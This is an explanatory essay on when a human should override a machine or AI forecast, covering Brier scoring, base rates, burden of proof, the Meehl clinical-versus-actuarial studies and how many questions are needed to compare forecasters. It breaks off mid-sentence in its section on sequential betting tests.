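# When should a human override a machine forecast? Base rates, prior belief and the burden of proof after a track record shifts

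## What it means to override a forecast

A forecast is an estimate of how likely a future event is. People make forecasts from experience and judgment, and they also get them from formulas, statistical tables and, in the last few years, AI systems that read the news and return a probability. Sometimes a person and a machine disagree, and someone has to choose which forecast to act on. For example, a parole board may doubt a risk score, or a shopkeeper may think the ordering software doesn't account for a local holiday. When is the person right to override the machine's forecast?

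The blogger Scott Alexander described a disagreement of this kind in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, published on Astral Codex Ten in July 2026. He had been trying out two AI forecasting services, FutureSearch and Preseen. Such services usually combine a language model, like those behind ChatGPT or Claude, with a program that guides it through extended research. One trial question was whether respiratory infections in the United States would fall by half by 2040. FutureSearch's system put the chance at 7%, after a five-minute run that cited 212 sources and cost $8. Preseen's system put it at 8.8%. A human superforecaster (someone whose forecasts have been among the most accurate in large tournaments) put it at 5 to 10%. The forecasts agreed, so Alexander did not have to choose between them.

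Alexander then asked about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on what data centers are doing. FutureSearch's system put the probability at 1%, and Preseen's put it at 2.2%. The movement Alexander belongs to had recently put its money and energy into bringing about this treaty. He admitted to an "uh oh" moment, then rejected both numbers because he thought the question was probably outside the range where such systems are good. Much of his essay is about how stubbornly other people will resist trusting AI forecasters, and he conceded that it was "a bad look" to reject them the first time they challenged his own worldview.

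Alexander's treaty question is still open. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold talks on superintelligence and set up a channel for communicating about incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that these measures come with no enforcement or verification. In November the US Treasury Secretary reported a further understanding that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but it appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither agreement is the treaty he asked about, though a hopeful person could take either as a first step.

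The outcome won't settle whether Alexander was right to reject the 1% forecast either, because events with a 1% chance do sometimes happen. Dan Schwarz, the chief executive of FutureSearch, says in an interview, The Transcript Desk's *AI Superforecasters Are Here*, that nobody can really know from a single outcome whether a forecast was good. Anyone judging Alexander's choice has to look at the evidence he had when he made it: how accurate the systems had been, on what kinds of question, and anything he knew that their forecasts had not taken into account.

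### Machine forecasts, defaults and base rates

A *machine forecast* is a prediction produced by a fixed procedure. The psychologists Grove and Meehl contrasted two ways of predicting behavior. A formal method uses an equation, a formula, a graph or an actuarial table to arrive at a probability, while a human judge reaches a conclusion informally, "in the head." An AI system built on a language model doesn't fit this definition perfectly, because it weighs considerations in prose, much as a person would, and may return a slightly different number if run twice. Its predictions still count as machine forecasts because no person adjusts them case by case, and because anyone can run the same system on a thousand other questions to measure its accuracy.

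To *override* a machine forecast is to replace it, or the action it recommends, with a person's own judgment in a particular case. A donor could accept the 1% forecast for the treaty and keep giving money to the campaign without overriding anything, because the decision also depends on how much the money raises the chance and how much the treaty would be worth. A gift that raised the chance from 1% to 1.1% might be an excellent use of funds. Alexander went further than such a donor and did not believe the 1% figure.

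The *default* is the source that people follow unless someone gives a sufficient reason to do otherwise. A default can rest on law or habit, but the most obvious ground for one is a *track record*, a forecaster's scored past forecasts on a stated kind of question. A track record covers only that kind of question, so a weather service's record on tomorrow's rain does not count as a record on next year's harvest.

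A *base rate* is how often an outcome occurs in a group of similar cases, called the *reference class*. Schwarz says human forecasters like to ask what happened the last ten times something like this occurred. But people can disagree about which cases are similar. For the treaty, one person might count past arms-control proposals between rival powers, and another might count every treaty that an activist movement has ever demanded. There is no reason to expect the two groups to have the same rate.

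A *prior* is the probability a person gives a claim before counting some new piece of evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives an example in which blood from a crime scene matches the defendant, and an expert testifies that 5% of unrelated people would match by coincidence. Suppose that before the test the defendant was one of 100 possible sources, so the prior was 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. The match is 20 times as likely if the blood is his as if it is not, so it raises the odds to 20 to 99. That is a probability of about 17%, not the 95% that the expert's figure might suggest. If the pool had been a town of 10,000, the same match would leave him at about 1 in 500. The evidence is equally strong in both cases, but the priors differ because they rest on different choices of reference class.

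People who dispute a machine's forecast can argue about two reference classes. They can disagree over which past events resemble the treaty, or over which of the machine's past forecasts resemble this one. Alexander's objection was about the second. He doubted that the machine's success on elections and wars carries over to an event so strange. He did not offer a better base rate for treaties, or any number of his own.

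### How to score a forecast

Judging a track record requires a way to score forecasts, and scoring probabilities is more complicated than counting right answers. Astral Codex Ten notes that a hit rate of 85% means nothing unless we know how hard the questions were, because a forecaster asked only whether the sun will rise can reach 100%.

The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all the questions. Lower is better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens. If it does not, the forecast leaned the wrong way and scores much worse, at (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49.

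The squaring has a purpose. In Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, the meteorologist Glenn Brier was worried about scoring systems that tempt weather forecasters to report something other than what they think. Under his score the temptation disappears. Imagine many events that each have a true chance of 70%. A forecaster who gives 70% every time averages 0.21. One who retreats to 50% averages 0.25, and one who announces certainty averages 0.30. Over the long run, then, forecasters do best by reporting their real estimate. (Brier added up the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so his original score runs from 0 to 2 and is exactly double the version given here.)

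*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so events given a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time. It is desirable, but a calibrated forecaster can still be of very little use. In Brier's example of ten forecasts, it rained on three occasions. Someone who gave a 30% chance of rain each time would have been perfectly calibrated and scored 0.21 on the modern scale. The actual forecasts did better, scoring about 0.095, because they were high on most of the occasions when it rained and low on most of the others. This ability to tell cases apart is most of what matters to a person deciding whether to trust a particular forecast.

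Forecasts of rare events are hard to compare with any scoring rule. Suppose a machine gives the treaty a 1% chance and a person gives it 10%. If there is no treaty, the machine scores 0.0001 and the person 0.01, where lower is better, and the gap is too small to notice. If there is a treaty, they score about 0.98 and 0.81. Over many such disagreements, the machine would score better if the events happened less than 5.5% of the time, and the person would score better if they happened more often. Finding out how often they happen would take at least dozens of comparable questions. Nobody has dozens of treaties like this one, so anyone who relies on either number is relying on a record of forecasts about other things.

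### The burden of proof

The burden of proof is a legal idea with two parts, one of which is who must supply the reasons. Prakken and Sartor's *A logical analysis of burdens of proof* defines the legal burden of persuasion as determining which party loses on an issue if the evidence is balanced. In a 1994 opinion for the US Supreme Court, Justice O'Connor described the Department of Labor's "true doubt" rule for certain benefits claims, including those under the Black Lung Benefits Act. Under that rule, the claimant won if the evidence was evenly balanced. If the burden had been on the claimant, the same evidence would have led to a loss. According to the Supreme Court in *Schaffer v. Weast*, the burden ordinarily falls on the party seeking relief, the one who wants the court to change something.

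The other part is how strong the reasons must be. Gardiner's *Legal Burdens of Proof and Statistical Evidence* lists the standards of proof in Anglo-American law and the percentages commentators usually attach to them. Most civil cases require a claim to be more likely than not, which means a probability above 50%. "Clear and convincing evidence," which applies to matters such as wills and child custody, is often put at 65 to 75%, and proof beyond reasonable doubt at 90 to 95%.

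In forecasting, the person who wants to depart from the default carries the burden of proof, like a party seeking relief in court. If the machine's forecast is the default, Alexander must give a reason for rejecting its 1%. Saying "I am not convinced" is not enough, because a tie goes to the machine. If his own judgment is the default, he needs a reason to adopt the machine's number. A track record can determine which is the default, so the burden may shift when the record does. Alexander's summary of the contests up to mid-2026 was that the best people and the best machines were too close to tell apart clearly, so those results give little help in choosing a default.

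Theorists of argument disagree about how well the legal idea of a burden of proof applies outside the courtroom, as *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) records. Hahn and Oaksford draw the most useful distinction in *The burden of proof and its role in argumentation* (2007). A court needs a threshold because it has to reach a practical decision. In a discussion, the aim is often just to raise or lower someone's degree of belief, and it need not matter whether that belief crosses any particular line. Alexander could have lowered his estimate a long way in response to the two forecasts without adopting either. He needs a threshold only when he has to choose between actions, such as continuing to fund the campaign or stopping. The burden of proof therefore applies most naturally to the act of overriding a forecast, and only loosely to belief.

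The presumption of innocence also differs from a default based on a track record because it doesn't depend on most defendants being innocent; a court would apply it even if nearly all of them were guilty. A default based on a track record should be dropped when the record no longer supports it. People who use forecasts should still follow the law in setting the burden in advance. *A Formal Model of Legal Proofs Standard and Burdens* (2010) explains that a court's burden of persuasion, once set, stays the same throughout the trial. Alexander's essay gives no sign that he had decided which questions he would trust the machines on before he saw their answers, and this is a large part of why the rejection looks bad. His reason may be good, but it would have been more persuasive if he had written it down before seeing the answers.

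Gardiner describes a legal puzzle in which a taxi of unknown color hits a woman at night in a town where one company, Red Taxi, runs 75% of the taxis. A court would not hold Red Taxi liable on that figure alone. It would be much readier to do so if the companies were of equal size and a witness who is right 70% of the time had seen a red taxi, even though the probability would then be lower. Many people feel the same resistance to a machine forecast because it seems to be about cases in general rather than the one at hand. But a court that finds Red Taxi liable blames the company and makes it pay. No one is on trial in a forecast about a treaty, so there is a much stronger case for following the more probable answer simply because it is more probable. The resistance deserves more respect when a judge or an employer will act on a forecast about a person.

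### Accuracy, belief and authority

Arguments about overriding a forecast tend to go wrong because people treat three questions as one: which source is more accurate on average, what to believe about the case at hand, and who has the authority to decide.

We can measure whether the human or the machine is more accurate on average by collecting forecasts from both on the same questions and comparing their scores once the outcomes are known. The result applies to that set of questions and may not hold for another.

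What to believe about a particular case depends on that fact, but also on any evidence the person has that the machine lacks. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, calls this the deference question: how much weight should a person rationally give to the view of an *epistemic authority* once they have recognized it as one? On the definition Lange adopts, a source is an epistemic authority for a person, in a particular domain and at a particular time, if the person rightly believes that it is prepared to help and is able to because it is in a substantially better position to know. The definition is deliberately relative, so the same system could be an authority for Alexander on next year's elections but not on the treaty, or an authority for him but not for a diplomat who has spent a career negotiating with Beijing.

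Authority to decide, meaning the right or power to do so, is different again. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, covers systems the Act classes as high-risk. In the version on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee such a system must be able, in any particular situation, to "disregard, override or reverse the output." The article does not make this power depend on whether their overrides improve the results, although it does require that they be in a position to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

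The article sets a stricter rule for certain biometric identification systems. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, except where the law considers this disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum. The rule places the burden of proof on the machine regardless of its track record. Legislators can have good reasons for this, since a false match may put the wrong person in a cell, but those reasons concern who should answer for the mistake. Judging whether a particular match is correct still requires knowing how often the system and its two human checkers have been right.

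## Why statistical rules usually predict better than experts

The earliest comparison between experts and a formula that Grove and Meehl know of comes from the Illinois parole system. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 men paroled from three state prisons. He took 21 facts from each man's record, such as his age, his offense and whether he had held a job. He gave the man one point for each fact that put him in a group with a below-average rate of parole violation, then added up the points.

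*Parole Prediction* (Schuessler, 1955) reprints the resulting table for 1,000 of the men. One of the 68 men with 16 points or more broke parole, compared with 19 of the 25 with fewer than five. Burgess (1936) remarked in *Protecting the Public by Parole and by Parole Prediction* that the statistics nearly always agreed with common sense, for example in showing that men who had worked steadily were good risks and single men were poor ones. Illinois began using such tables to advise its parole board in 1933.

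Prison psychiatrists had also judged the men's chances. Most accounts give results for two of them:

| Forecaster | Correct when predicting success | Correct when predicting failure |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's points, predicting success at 10 or more | 86% | 51% |
| Burgess's points, predicting success at 7 or more | 76% | 69% |

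The points have two rows because writers who retell the study draw the line between success and failure in different places. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) draws it at ten points, where the formula equals or beats both psychiatrists at predicting both success and failure. The psychologist Paul Meehl's figures, as extracted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, match a line at seven points, where the formula is worse than the psychiatrists at predicting success but much better at predicting failure.

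The comparison was slightly unfair to both sides. The psychiatrists could mark a man as doubtful, and their percentages leave out at least some of those cases, while Burgess's points gave a prediction for every man. But Burgess tested his points on the same men whose records he had used to build them. Grove and Meehl think this made little difference, because he had so many cases and did not try to fit the best weights.

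Even so, the formula was not very accurate. In the reprinted table, 285 of the 1,000 men broke parole, so a person who predicted success for everybody would have made 285 mistakes. Using the formula's points would have led to 243 mistakes with a cutoff of seven and 278 with a cutoff of ten. Schuessler describes a review of 22 such tables in which the tables reduced errors by an average of 16% compared with using the overall rate alone.

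### Meehl's question

In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl generalized comparisons like this one by asking whether a statistical rule or a trained professional predicts more accurately from the same set of facts about a person.

Recht sets out three conditions for comparing statistical rules with experts. The possible outcomes must be few and known in advance, such as whether a prisoner will break parole, since Meehl thought clinicians were indispensable for open-ended questions. The rule and the expert must have the same information. And they must be judged on their average accuracy, so a brilliant guess counts no more than any other correct guess.

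Meehl was asking how people combine facts, and the facts themselves could be subjective impressions. In 1941 Wittman made a 30-item scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Several items were psychiatrists' own impressions, including whether a patient had what Freudians call an anal or an oral character. Adding up the items still predicted responses far better than the psychiatric staff's prognoses. Based on the percentages that Grove and Meehl reproduce, the scale was right for about 81% of 343 patients and the staff for about 45%.

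The experts often had more information than the formula. At the University of Minnesota, Sarbin asked counselors to predict the grades of 162 new students. The counselors had test scores, a personality inventory, an eight-page form and an interview with each student. A clerk predicted the same grades by putting only high school rank and an aptitude score into an equation. For men, the correlations between prediction and result (1 would be perfect, 0 useless) were .45 for the clerk and .35 for the counselors. For women, they were .70 and .69. Meehl treated the result as a tie.

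In Melton's larger study of 543 students, the equation did better than the average counselor. Counselors who knew the equation's answer before giving their own tended to do worse than the equation alone, though this result was only borderline significant.

Meehl reviewed 16 to 20 studies, depending on how strictly one selects them, and in all but one the statistical method was about as good as the clinician or better. He drew cautious conclusions because nearly all the studies concerned success in training, repeat offending or recovery from serious mental illness, and most contained little information about how skilled the clinicians were.

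### Seventy years of comparisons

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a 2000 review by Grove, Zald and colleagues, pooled 136 studies of health and human behavior. On average, formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians. By Grove and Meehl's count, formulas were clearly better in 64 studies, clinicians were clearly better in 8, and the other 64 were roughly ties. "Clearly better" meant a gap about as large as the one between 60% and 50% correct.

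*The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues, 2006) found much the same for predictions by mental health practitioners. Of the 48 comparisons in its strictest sample, 52% favored the statistical method, 10% favored the clinician, and 38% showed similar performance.

Experts seldom beat formulas, but so many of the comparisons were ties that "formulas beat experts" is too strong a summary. Grove and Meehl would give the ties to the formula because it is cheaper, which puts the burden of proof on the clinician. Meehl once estimated that making a decision in a hospital case conference cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula.

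Grove and Meehl had hoped that the eight studies in which clinicians did better would point to fields where experts have an advantage, but those studies had nothing obvious in common. Experience and professional training made no real difference either. In most of the 136 studies, the clinicians had all the information the formula had and more, and the formula never had more information than they did.

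In medicine, the evidence for statistical models now looks less one-sided. Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination*, reviewed 41 studies that compared doctors with models at predicting the course of an illness. Models were better at ranking patients by risk in 31 comparisons, doctors were better in 35, and 58 showed no significant difference. The median score was 0.73 for models and 0.71 for doctors, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Only four studies compared calibration, and the models did better in those. So a doctor may rank patients as well as a model does but still be worse at estimating whether a patient's risk is 10% or 30%.

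Almost all of these studies had a high risk of bias, so they don't establish that doctors now predict as well as formulas. But they are a good reason not to assume that a published medical formula predicts better than a doctor until someone has compared the two. The statistician Cosma Shalizi's notebook *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004, since updated) records a similar doubt about decision rules in emergency medicine. Shalizi adds that a rule that doesn't help a good clinician might still help a bad one.

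### Where experts lose accuracy

The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that people, including experts, are good at picking out the facts that matter but bad at combining them. His best example is a study by Hillel Einhorn of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom later died. Expert doctors examined each patient's biopsy, coded its features, and then rated how severe the disease was. Their overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but the features they had coded did predict survival once Einhorn combined them in a statistical formula.

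Experts predict less accurately partly because they are inconsistent. A judge who sees the same file on two different days may give two different answers. Researchers can measure how much this inconsistency reduces accuracy by fitting a formula to the judge's past predictions and using it in the judge's place. The formula applies the judge's usual weights the same way every time, and it is fitted without data on the actual outcomes. In one study, psychology students at the University of Illinois predicted other students' grades from ten measures, and the formula derived from each judge was more accurate than that judge.

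Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, use an equation that shows why this can happen. Leaving out one term for the moment, it is:

r = G × Rₑ × Rₛ

Here r is the judge's accuracy, measured as the correlation between predictions and outcomes. G is the judge's knowledge, measured by how closely the predictions implied by the judge's weights agree with those of the best linear formula. Rₑ is how well that best formula predicts the outcome, and Rₛ is how consistently the judge's answers follow any linear formula. Suppose G is .9, Rₑ is .6 and Rₛ is .8. The judge's accuracy is then .9 × .6 × .8, or about .43. A formula that applies the judge's weights is perfectly consistent, so its Rₛ is 1 and its accuracy is .9 × .6 = .54.

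The missing term covers any valid insight that a linear formula can't express, such as noticing that two facts matter only in combination. If judges had much of this insight, replacing them with linear copies of themselves would make predictions worse. Kaufmann and Wittmann pooled 35 studies and found that the copies did better overall, though not in every study. They found no clear evidence that the benefit depended on the field or on whether the judge was an expert.

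A statistical model that copies a judge also copies the judge's mistakes about which facts matter most. This seems to have been the problem in the Hodgkin's study, where the pathologists looked at the right features but gave them the wrong weights. Kaufmann and Wittmann's figures show that replacing the pathologists with a model of their own judgments changed accuracy by only −.01, so making them more consistent would not have helped.

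Experts also neglect base rates. About 28.5% of the men in Burgess's table broke parole, which is odds of roughly 1 to 2.5, so a warning sign would have to be at least two and a half times as common among violators as among other men before failure became more likely than success. Only 30% of the men whom the first psychiatrist expected to fail did so. If he was judging a similar mix of men, he did hardly better than picking names at random, and he would have been right more often by predicting success for all of them. He may have been cautious and named anyone who worried him, but that would make his list a poor guide to who would probably break parole.

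### Why crude formulas work

A formula can predict better than experts without having the right weights, because the weights matter surprisingly little. Dawes reported a study of 111 graduate students at the University of Oregon, whose teachers had rated their performance. He tried to predict the ratings from an entrance exam score, undergraduate grades, and how selective the student's college had been. When he fitted the weights to part of the data and tested them on the rest, the predictions had a correlation of .38 with the teachers' ratings. When he put the three measures on a common scale and counted them equally, the correlation was .48. For the admissions committee's own ratings, it was only .19.

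The comparison with the committee is less reliable than it looks. Only 23 of the students had committee ratings on a comparable scale, and the committee had already admitted all of them. It may have been good at spotting hopeless applicants, but we can't tell from these data.

The success of equal weights has better support. Schuessler describes a study of 1,192 Minnesota parole cases in which weighted and unweighted scores ranked the men in nearly the same order, with a correlation of .92. Another researcher found that 12 of Burgess's 21 factors worked as well as all 21. Once someone has chosen sensible facts and knows whether each one raises or lowers the forecast, most ways of adding them up give similar answers. Fitted weights also need 15 or 20 cases per factor, according to Dawes, and with fewer, the fitting picks up chance patterns in the sample.

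Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, calls such models "almost laughably simple." One of Dawes's models predicts whether a couple is happy by subtracting how often they fight from how often they have sex. In the first group he tried it on, 28 of the 30 happy couples had sex more often than they argued, and all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they had sex.

Fitted weights can predict better than equal weights. Across the 136 studies, Grove and Meehl found that formulas with fitted weights did best and that simple sums of raw scores did less well. An organization with thousands of past cases should probably fit its weights. One with only 50 can still add up points, so the lack of a fitted model is a weak reason to go back to intuition.

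### The best forecast for people with the same data

Recht offers an explanation that does not depend on psychology. If we group people who have the same recorded data, Meehl's rules require a forecaster to give everyone in a group the same forecast, because the data do not distinguish them.

Suppose that a share q of one group will break parole, and that the forecaster gives each member a probability p. Under the Brier score, each man who breaks parole adds (1 − p)² and each man who does not adds p². The average for the group is

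q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

which rearranges to

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster cannot control the second part. The first part is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so the best forecast for everyone in the group is the outcome's rate in that group.

In Burgess's table, 88 men had exactly ten points, and about 34% of them broke parole. Forecasting 34% for each man gives an average score of about 0.225, and using any other single number for all of them gives a worse score.

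The same reasoning applies when some mistakes are worse than others. If releasing a man who breaks parole is three times as bad as holding a man who would have kept it, the board should hold anyone whose risk is above 25%. In Burgess's table, this means holding the men with ten points and releasing those with eleven, whose violation rate was about 23%. A different ratio would change the threshold, but the only fact about the men that the board would need is still their group's violation rate.

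### Is the comparison rigged?

Recht calls the contest between experts and formulas a rigged game, in which statistical rules are more accurate "almost by definition." If forecasts are judged by their average score, the best forecast is a rate, so a method that works by counting rates has an enormous advantage.

This overstates what the derivation proves. It identifies the best forecast but doesn't determine who will come closest to it. A psychiatrist who had followed hundreds of parolees might also have said 34% for a man with ten points, and would then have scored as well as the table. Formulas can also miss the best forecast. The optimal rate in the derivation is calculated after all the outcomes are known, while a real formula has to estimate it from past cases, and that estimate can become outdated. There may also be too few past cases. Burgess had 3,000 men, but 21 yes-or-no facts have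 more than two million possible combinations, so he used the points total to merge the men into groups large enough to estimate a rate. If the result were true by definition, the 136 studies would have been unnecessary, and doctors could not have matched the models in 2024.

Recht's argument about the conditions is stronger. Requiring both sides to use the same data removes one of the main ways an expert could win. Suppose a psychiatrist had noticed something, not in the records, that split the 88 men into two equal groups, with nine violators in one and 21 in the other. Forecasting each group's own rate would have improved the average score from 0.225 to 0.206. Meehl allowed for this, giving the example of a man whose broken leg will keep him from his usual trip to the movies. But he wanted to check how often clinicians were right when they claimed to have spotted such an exception. The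 experts in these studies often had extra information, but on the whole it did not help them enough to win.

The scoring also omits benefits to the individual patient or defendant that doctors and judges often consider, and Recht worries that routine deference to formulas will erode their expertise. Shalizi, drawing on the law professor Sonja Starr, adds that a formula that is excellent at predicting whether a man will offend again under present conditions may be no help in predicting how a longer sentence would change his behavior.

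If someone simply wants to be right as often as possible, none of this is a reason to override the formula, because they have already accepted the rules that Recht calls rigged. Someone who rejects a formula because it is unfair or answers the wrong question may be right to do so, but should not expect more accurate predictions as a result.

### The objection that each person is unique

Many clinicians objected to predicting a person's behavior from a group. In a 1942 passage that Recht quotes, the psychologist Gordon Allport wrote that psychological causation is "always personal and never actuarial." Suppose that 80% of delinquents from broken homes offend again. Allport denied that a particular delinquent from a broken home therefore has an 80% chance of doing so. He argued that the boy will either offend again or not, and that we could say which if we knew all the causes at work in his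 life.

As Allport said, the boy will either offend again or not. But the forecaster does not know which, and the 80% describes the forecaster's evidence. A forecaster who says 80% for every such boy will score better on average than one who is certain that each will offend again. To do better still, the forecaster needs to know more about the causes, and Allport gave no reason to think that clinicians usually know enough about them.

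The British epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill answered the medical version of the objection in 1952. He said that if every patient is unique, the statistician has nothing to count, but "the bottom falls out of the clinical approach" too. A doctor who recommends a treatment because it worked before is also relying on past patients, perhaps only two or three.

Grove and Meehl reply with a thought experiment in which a dictator orders you to pick one of two revolvers and fire it at your own head. One has a single live round in its six chambers and the other has five. You will do this only once, so there is no long-run average to consider, but everyone would still pick the revolver with one round.

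These replies rebut the claim that group rates are irrelevant to individuals, but they don't settle which reference class to use, which Grove and Meehl accept is a real problem. A man with ten points also belongs to many groups that Burgess never counted, such as men with a brother willing to employ them. A psychiatrist who says "this one is different" may have noticed such a group. If so, the psychiatrist can name the difference, and someone can find out how often men who share it break parole.

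## How much evidence should reverse a default

Suppose an agency has always relied on an experienced human forecaster and is now testing an AI system. Before seeing any results, the agency's director thinks the odds are 9 to 1 that the human forecasts better. The two then forecast the same questions, and whichever has the lower Brier score on a question wins it. How far ahead must the AI system get before the director should make it the default?

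The director first has to say what "better" would look like. Suppose the better of the two, whichever it is, wins 55% of questions. A machine win then has a probability of 0.55 if the machine is better and 0.45 if the human is, so it multiplies the odds in the machine's favor by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22. A human win divides them by the same number. The odds that the machine is better are therefore

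(1/9) × (0.55/0.45)ⁿ

where n is the machine's net lead, its wins minus its losses. A lead of 11 multiplies the odds by about 9, which cancels the director's prior and leaves the odds even. A lead of 22 multiplies them by about 83, which makes them roughly 9 to 1 for the machine. A machine that wins 55% of questions gains one net win every ten questions on average, so it needs about 220 questions to build that lead. It could also be unlucky. About 8% of the time, the better machine would be level or behind after 220 questions.

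The size of the gap between the forecasters matters far more than the strength of the prior. A director who started at 99 to 1 would need a lead of 23 to reach even odds, which takes about 230 questions instead of 110. If the better forecaster won only 52% of questions, the original director would need nearly 700 questions to reach even odds and nearly 1,400 to reach 9 to 1 in its favor. If it won 60%, the director would need only 27 and 54.

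The calculation leaves out the possibility that the two are equally good. A machine that wins 506 questions and loses 495 has a lead of 11, so the formula gives it the same even odds as a machine that wins 11 and loses none. But the longer record is about 50 times as likely if each side wins half the time as it is if either side wins 55% of the time. A director with that record should conclude that the two are about equally good and choose between them on other grounds, such as price.

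Counting wins also ignores their size. Suppose the machine gives nine events a 72% chance each, the human gives them 70%, and all nine happen. The machine then gives a tenth event 99%, the human gives it 70%, and it does not happen. The machine was closer on nine of the ten questions but has the worse Brier score. The comparisons below therefore use the difference in Brier scores.

### Questions that share an answer

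Multiplying the odds once per question assumes that each result is independent evidence. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where this assumption fails. In September 2024, a forecaster answers many questions about American politics and economics in 2025, and a large share of the answers depend on who wins the presidential election. A single correct guess about the winner may lead to good results on dozens of questions.

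If the agency's 220 questions came in groups of five, and whichever forecaster won one question in a group won all five, the director would have only 44 separate results. A machine that won 55% of the groups would still lead by 22 questions on average, but by only 4.4 groups. The odds would still favor the human by almost 4 to 1.

Real questions usually overlap less than this, but the effect can be large. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) examined a reading test for language models with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for shared passages made the standard error of the score (its typical sampling error) about three times as large. Because standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent questions, the test was only as precise as one with about 1,000 independent questions. Questions in a forecasting contest aren't labeled by the event they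 depend on, so someone has to judge which ones belong together.

Shared answers also distort rankings. A forecaster who treats a 50-50 election as certain will score very well half the time and very badly the other half, and so has a better chance of finishing first than one who reports honest probabilities. Paleka and colleagues conclude that the top scorer among many systems is probably not as good as its score. They recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, so that no single event decides the result. A director who chose the machine because it topped a leaderboard should count only its wins since then.

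### Failing to find a difference

Recent contests between people and AI systems have often ended without a clear winner. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of professionals beat a team of bots by 0.26 points per question, with a p-value of 0.935, so two equally good teams would end up at least this far apart 93.5% of the time. Wilson concludes that the sample doesn't give enough evidence to confirm that the professionals were ahead. This doesn't show that the teams are equal.

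The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes several systems as "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters, with p-values of 0.41 for the best system and about 0.15 for the others. Parity may well be the right conclusion, but these p-values alone don't establish it, because a small enough contest will show no statistically significant difference between almost any two forecasters.

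How many questions would be enough? Miller gives a formula that, in its simplest form, is

n = 7.85 × s² / g²

Here g is the true gap in average score, and s is the standard deviation of the score difference across questions. The 7.85 comes from two conventional choices, a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. In Miller's example, the gap is 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 and s² is 1/9, so the test needs 969 questions.

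Brier scores need their own value of s. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared the median superforecaster with prediction-market prices on 57 questions. The superforecasters did better by 0.0173, with a 95% interval from 0.0016 to 0.0354. The width of that interval implies an s of about 0.065. The superforecasters had seen earlier market prices for these questions, which probably kept their forecasts close to the market's. Two forecasters working separately may differ more, so the table also includes an s twice as large.

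| True gap in Brier score | Questions needed, s = 0.065 | Questions needed, s = 0.13 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 80 | 330 |
| 0.01 | 330 | 1,300 |
| 0.005 | 1,300 | 5,300 |
| 0.002 | 8,300 | 33,000 |

Small gaps in average score can reflect sizeable errors in probability. A forecaster who misses the true probability by 10 percentage points on every question scores only 0.01 worse, on average, than one who gets it right. Missing by 7 points worsens the score by about 0.005. A 7-point difference would change many decisions, but a contest would need more than a thousand independent questions to detect it reliably.

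A simulation from the forecasting platform Metaculus, *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world*, gives similar results. It compared a perfect forecaster, who always knew the true probability, with others whose forecasts contained random errors. With 100 questions, a fairly large difference in skill was statistically significant less than half the time. With 50 questions, a forecaster who was off by 6.5 points on average beat the perfect one about 24% of the time.

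To show that two forecasters are equal, someone must first choose a margin, the largest gap that would not matter. *Logistic Regression Equivalence* (2023) describes such a test for two models' Brier scores, in which the models count as equivalent only if the data rule out a difference larger than the margin. If the agency's director chooses a margin of 0.005 and the forecasters really are equal, the test needs about 1,450 questions to have an 80% chance of showing it, using the smaller spread in the table. Detecting a gap the size of the margin takes slightly fewer questions.

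A director who can't collect that many questions still has to choose between the human and the machine. An inconclusive contest barely changes the director's prior belief, so if that belief favored the human, the human remains the default. The director should then say that the choice rests on the earlier belief, not on the contest.

### Checking the score as results come in

The sample-size formula assumes that the director checks the score only once, after all the questions have resolved. In practice, people check it repeatedly. If the director runs an ordinary 5% test after every question and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm rises well above 5%. With enough questions, the director would declare a winner between two identical forecasters.

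*Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) solves this problem with a method based on betting. In a simple version, the director starts with an imaginary $1 and bets a tenth of the current total on the machine before each question, at even odds. The total grows by 10% when the machine wins and shrinks by 10% when it loses. If the machine has no more than a 50% chance of winning any question, the director can't expect to make money. Ville's inequality then implies that the total has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching $20, however long the betting continues.

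The director can therefore check after every question and switch as soon as the total reaches $20, with no more than a 5% risk of a false alarm. A machine with a true win rate of 55% would need about 600 questions on average to reach $20. To also test whether the human is better, the director can run a second set of bets on the human and wait for either total to reach $40.

The full method uses the size of each score difference. Let D be the human's Brier score minus the machine's on a question, so that a positive D favors the machine. After t questions, the director's total is

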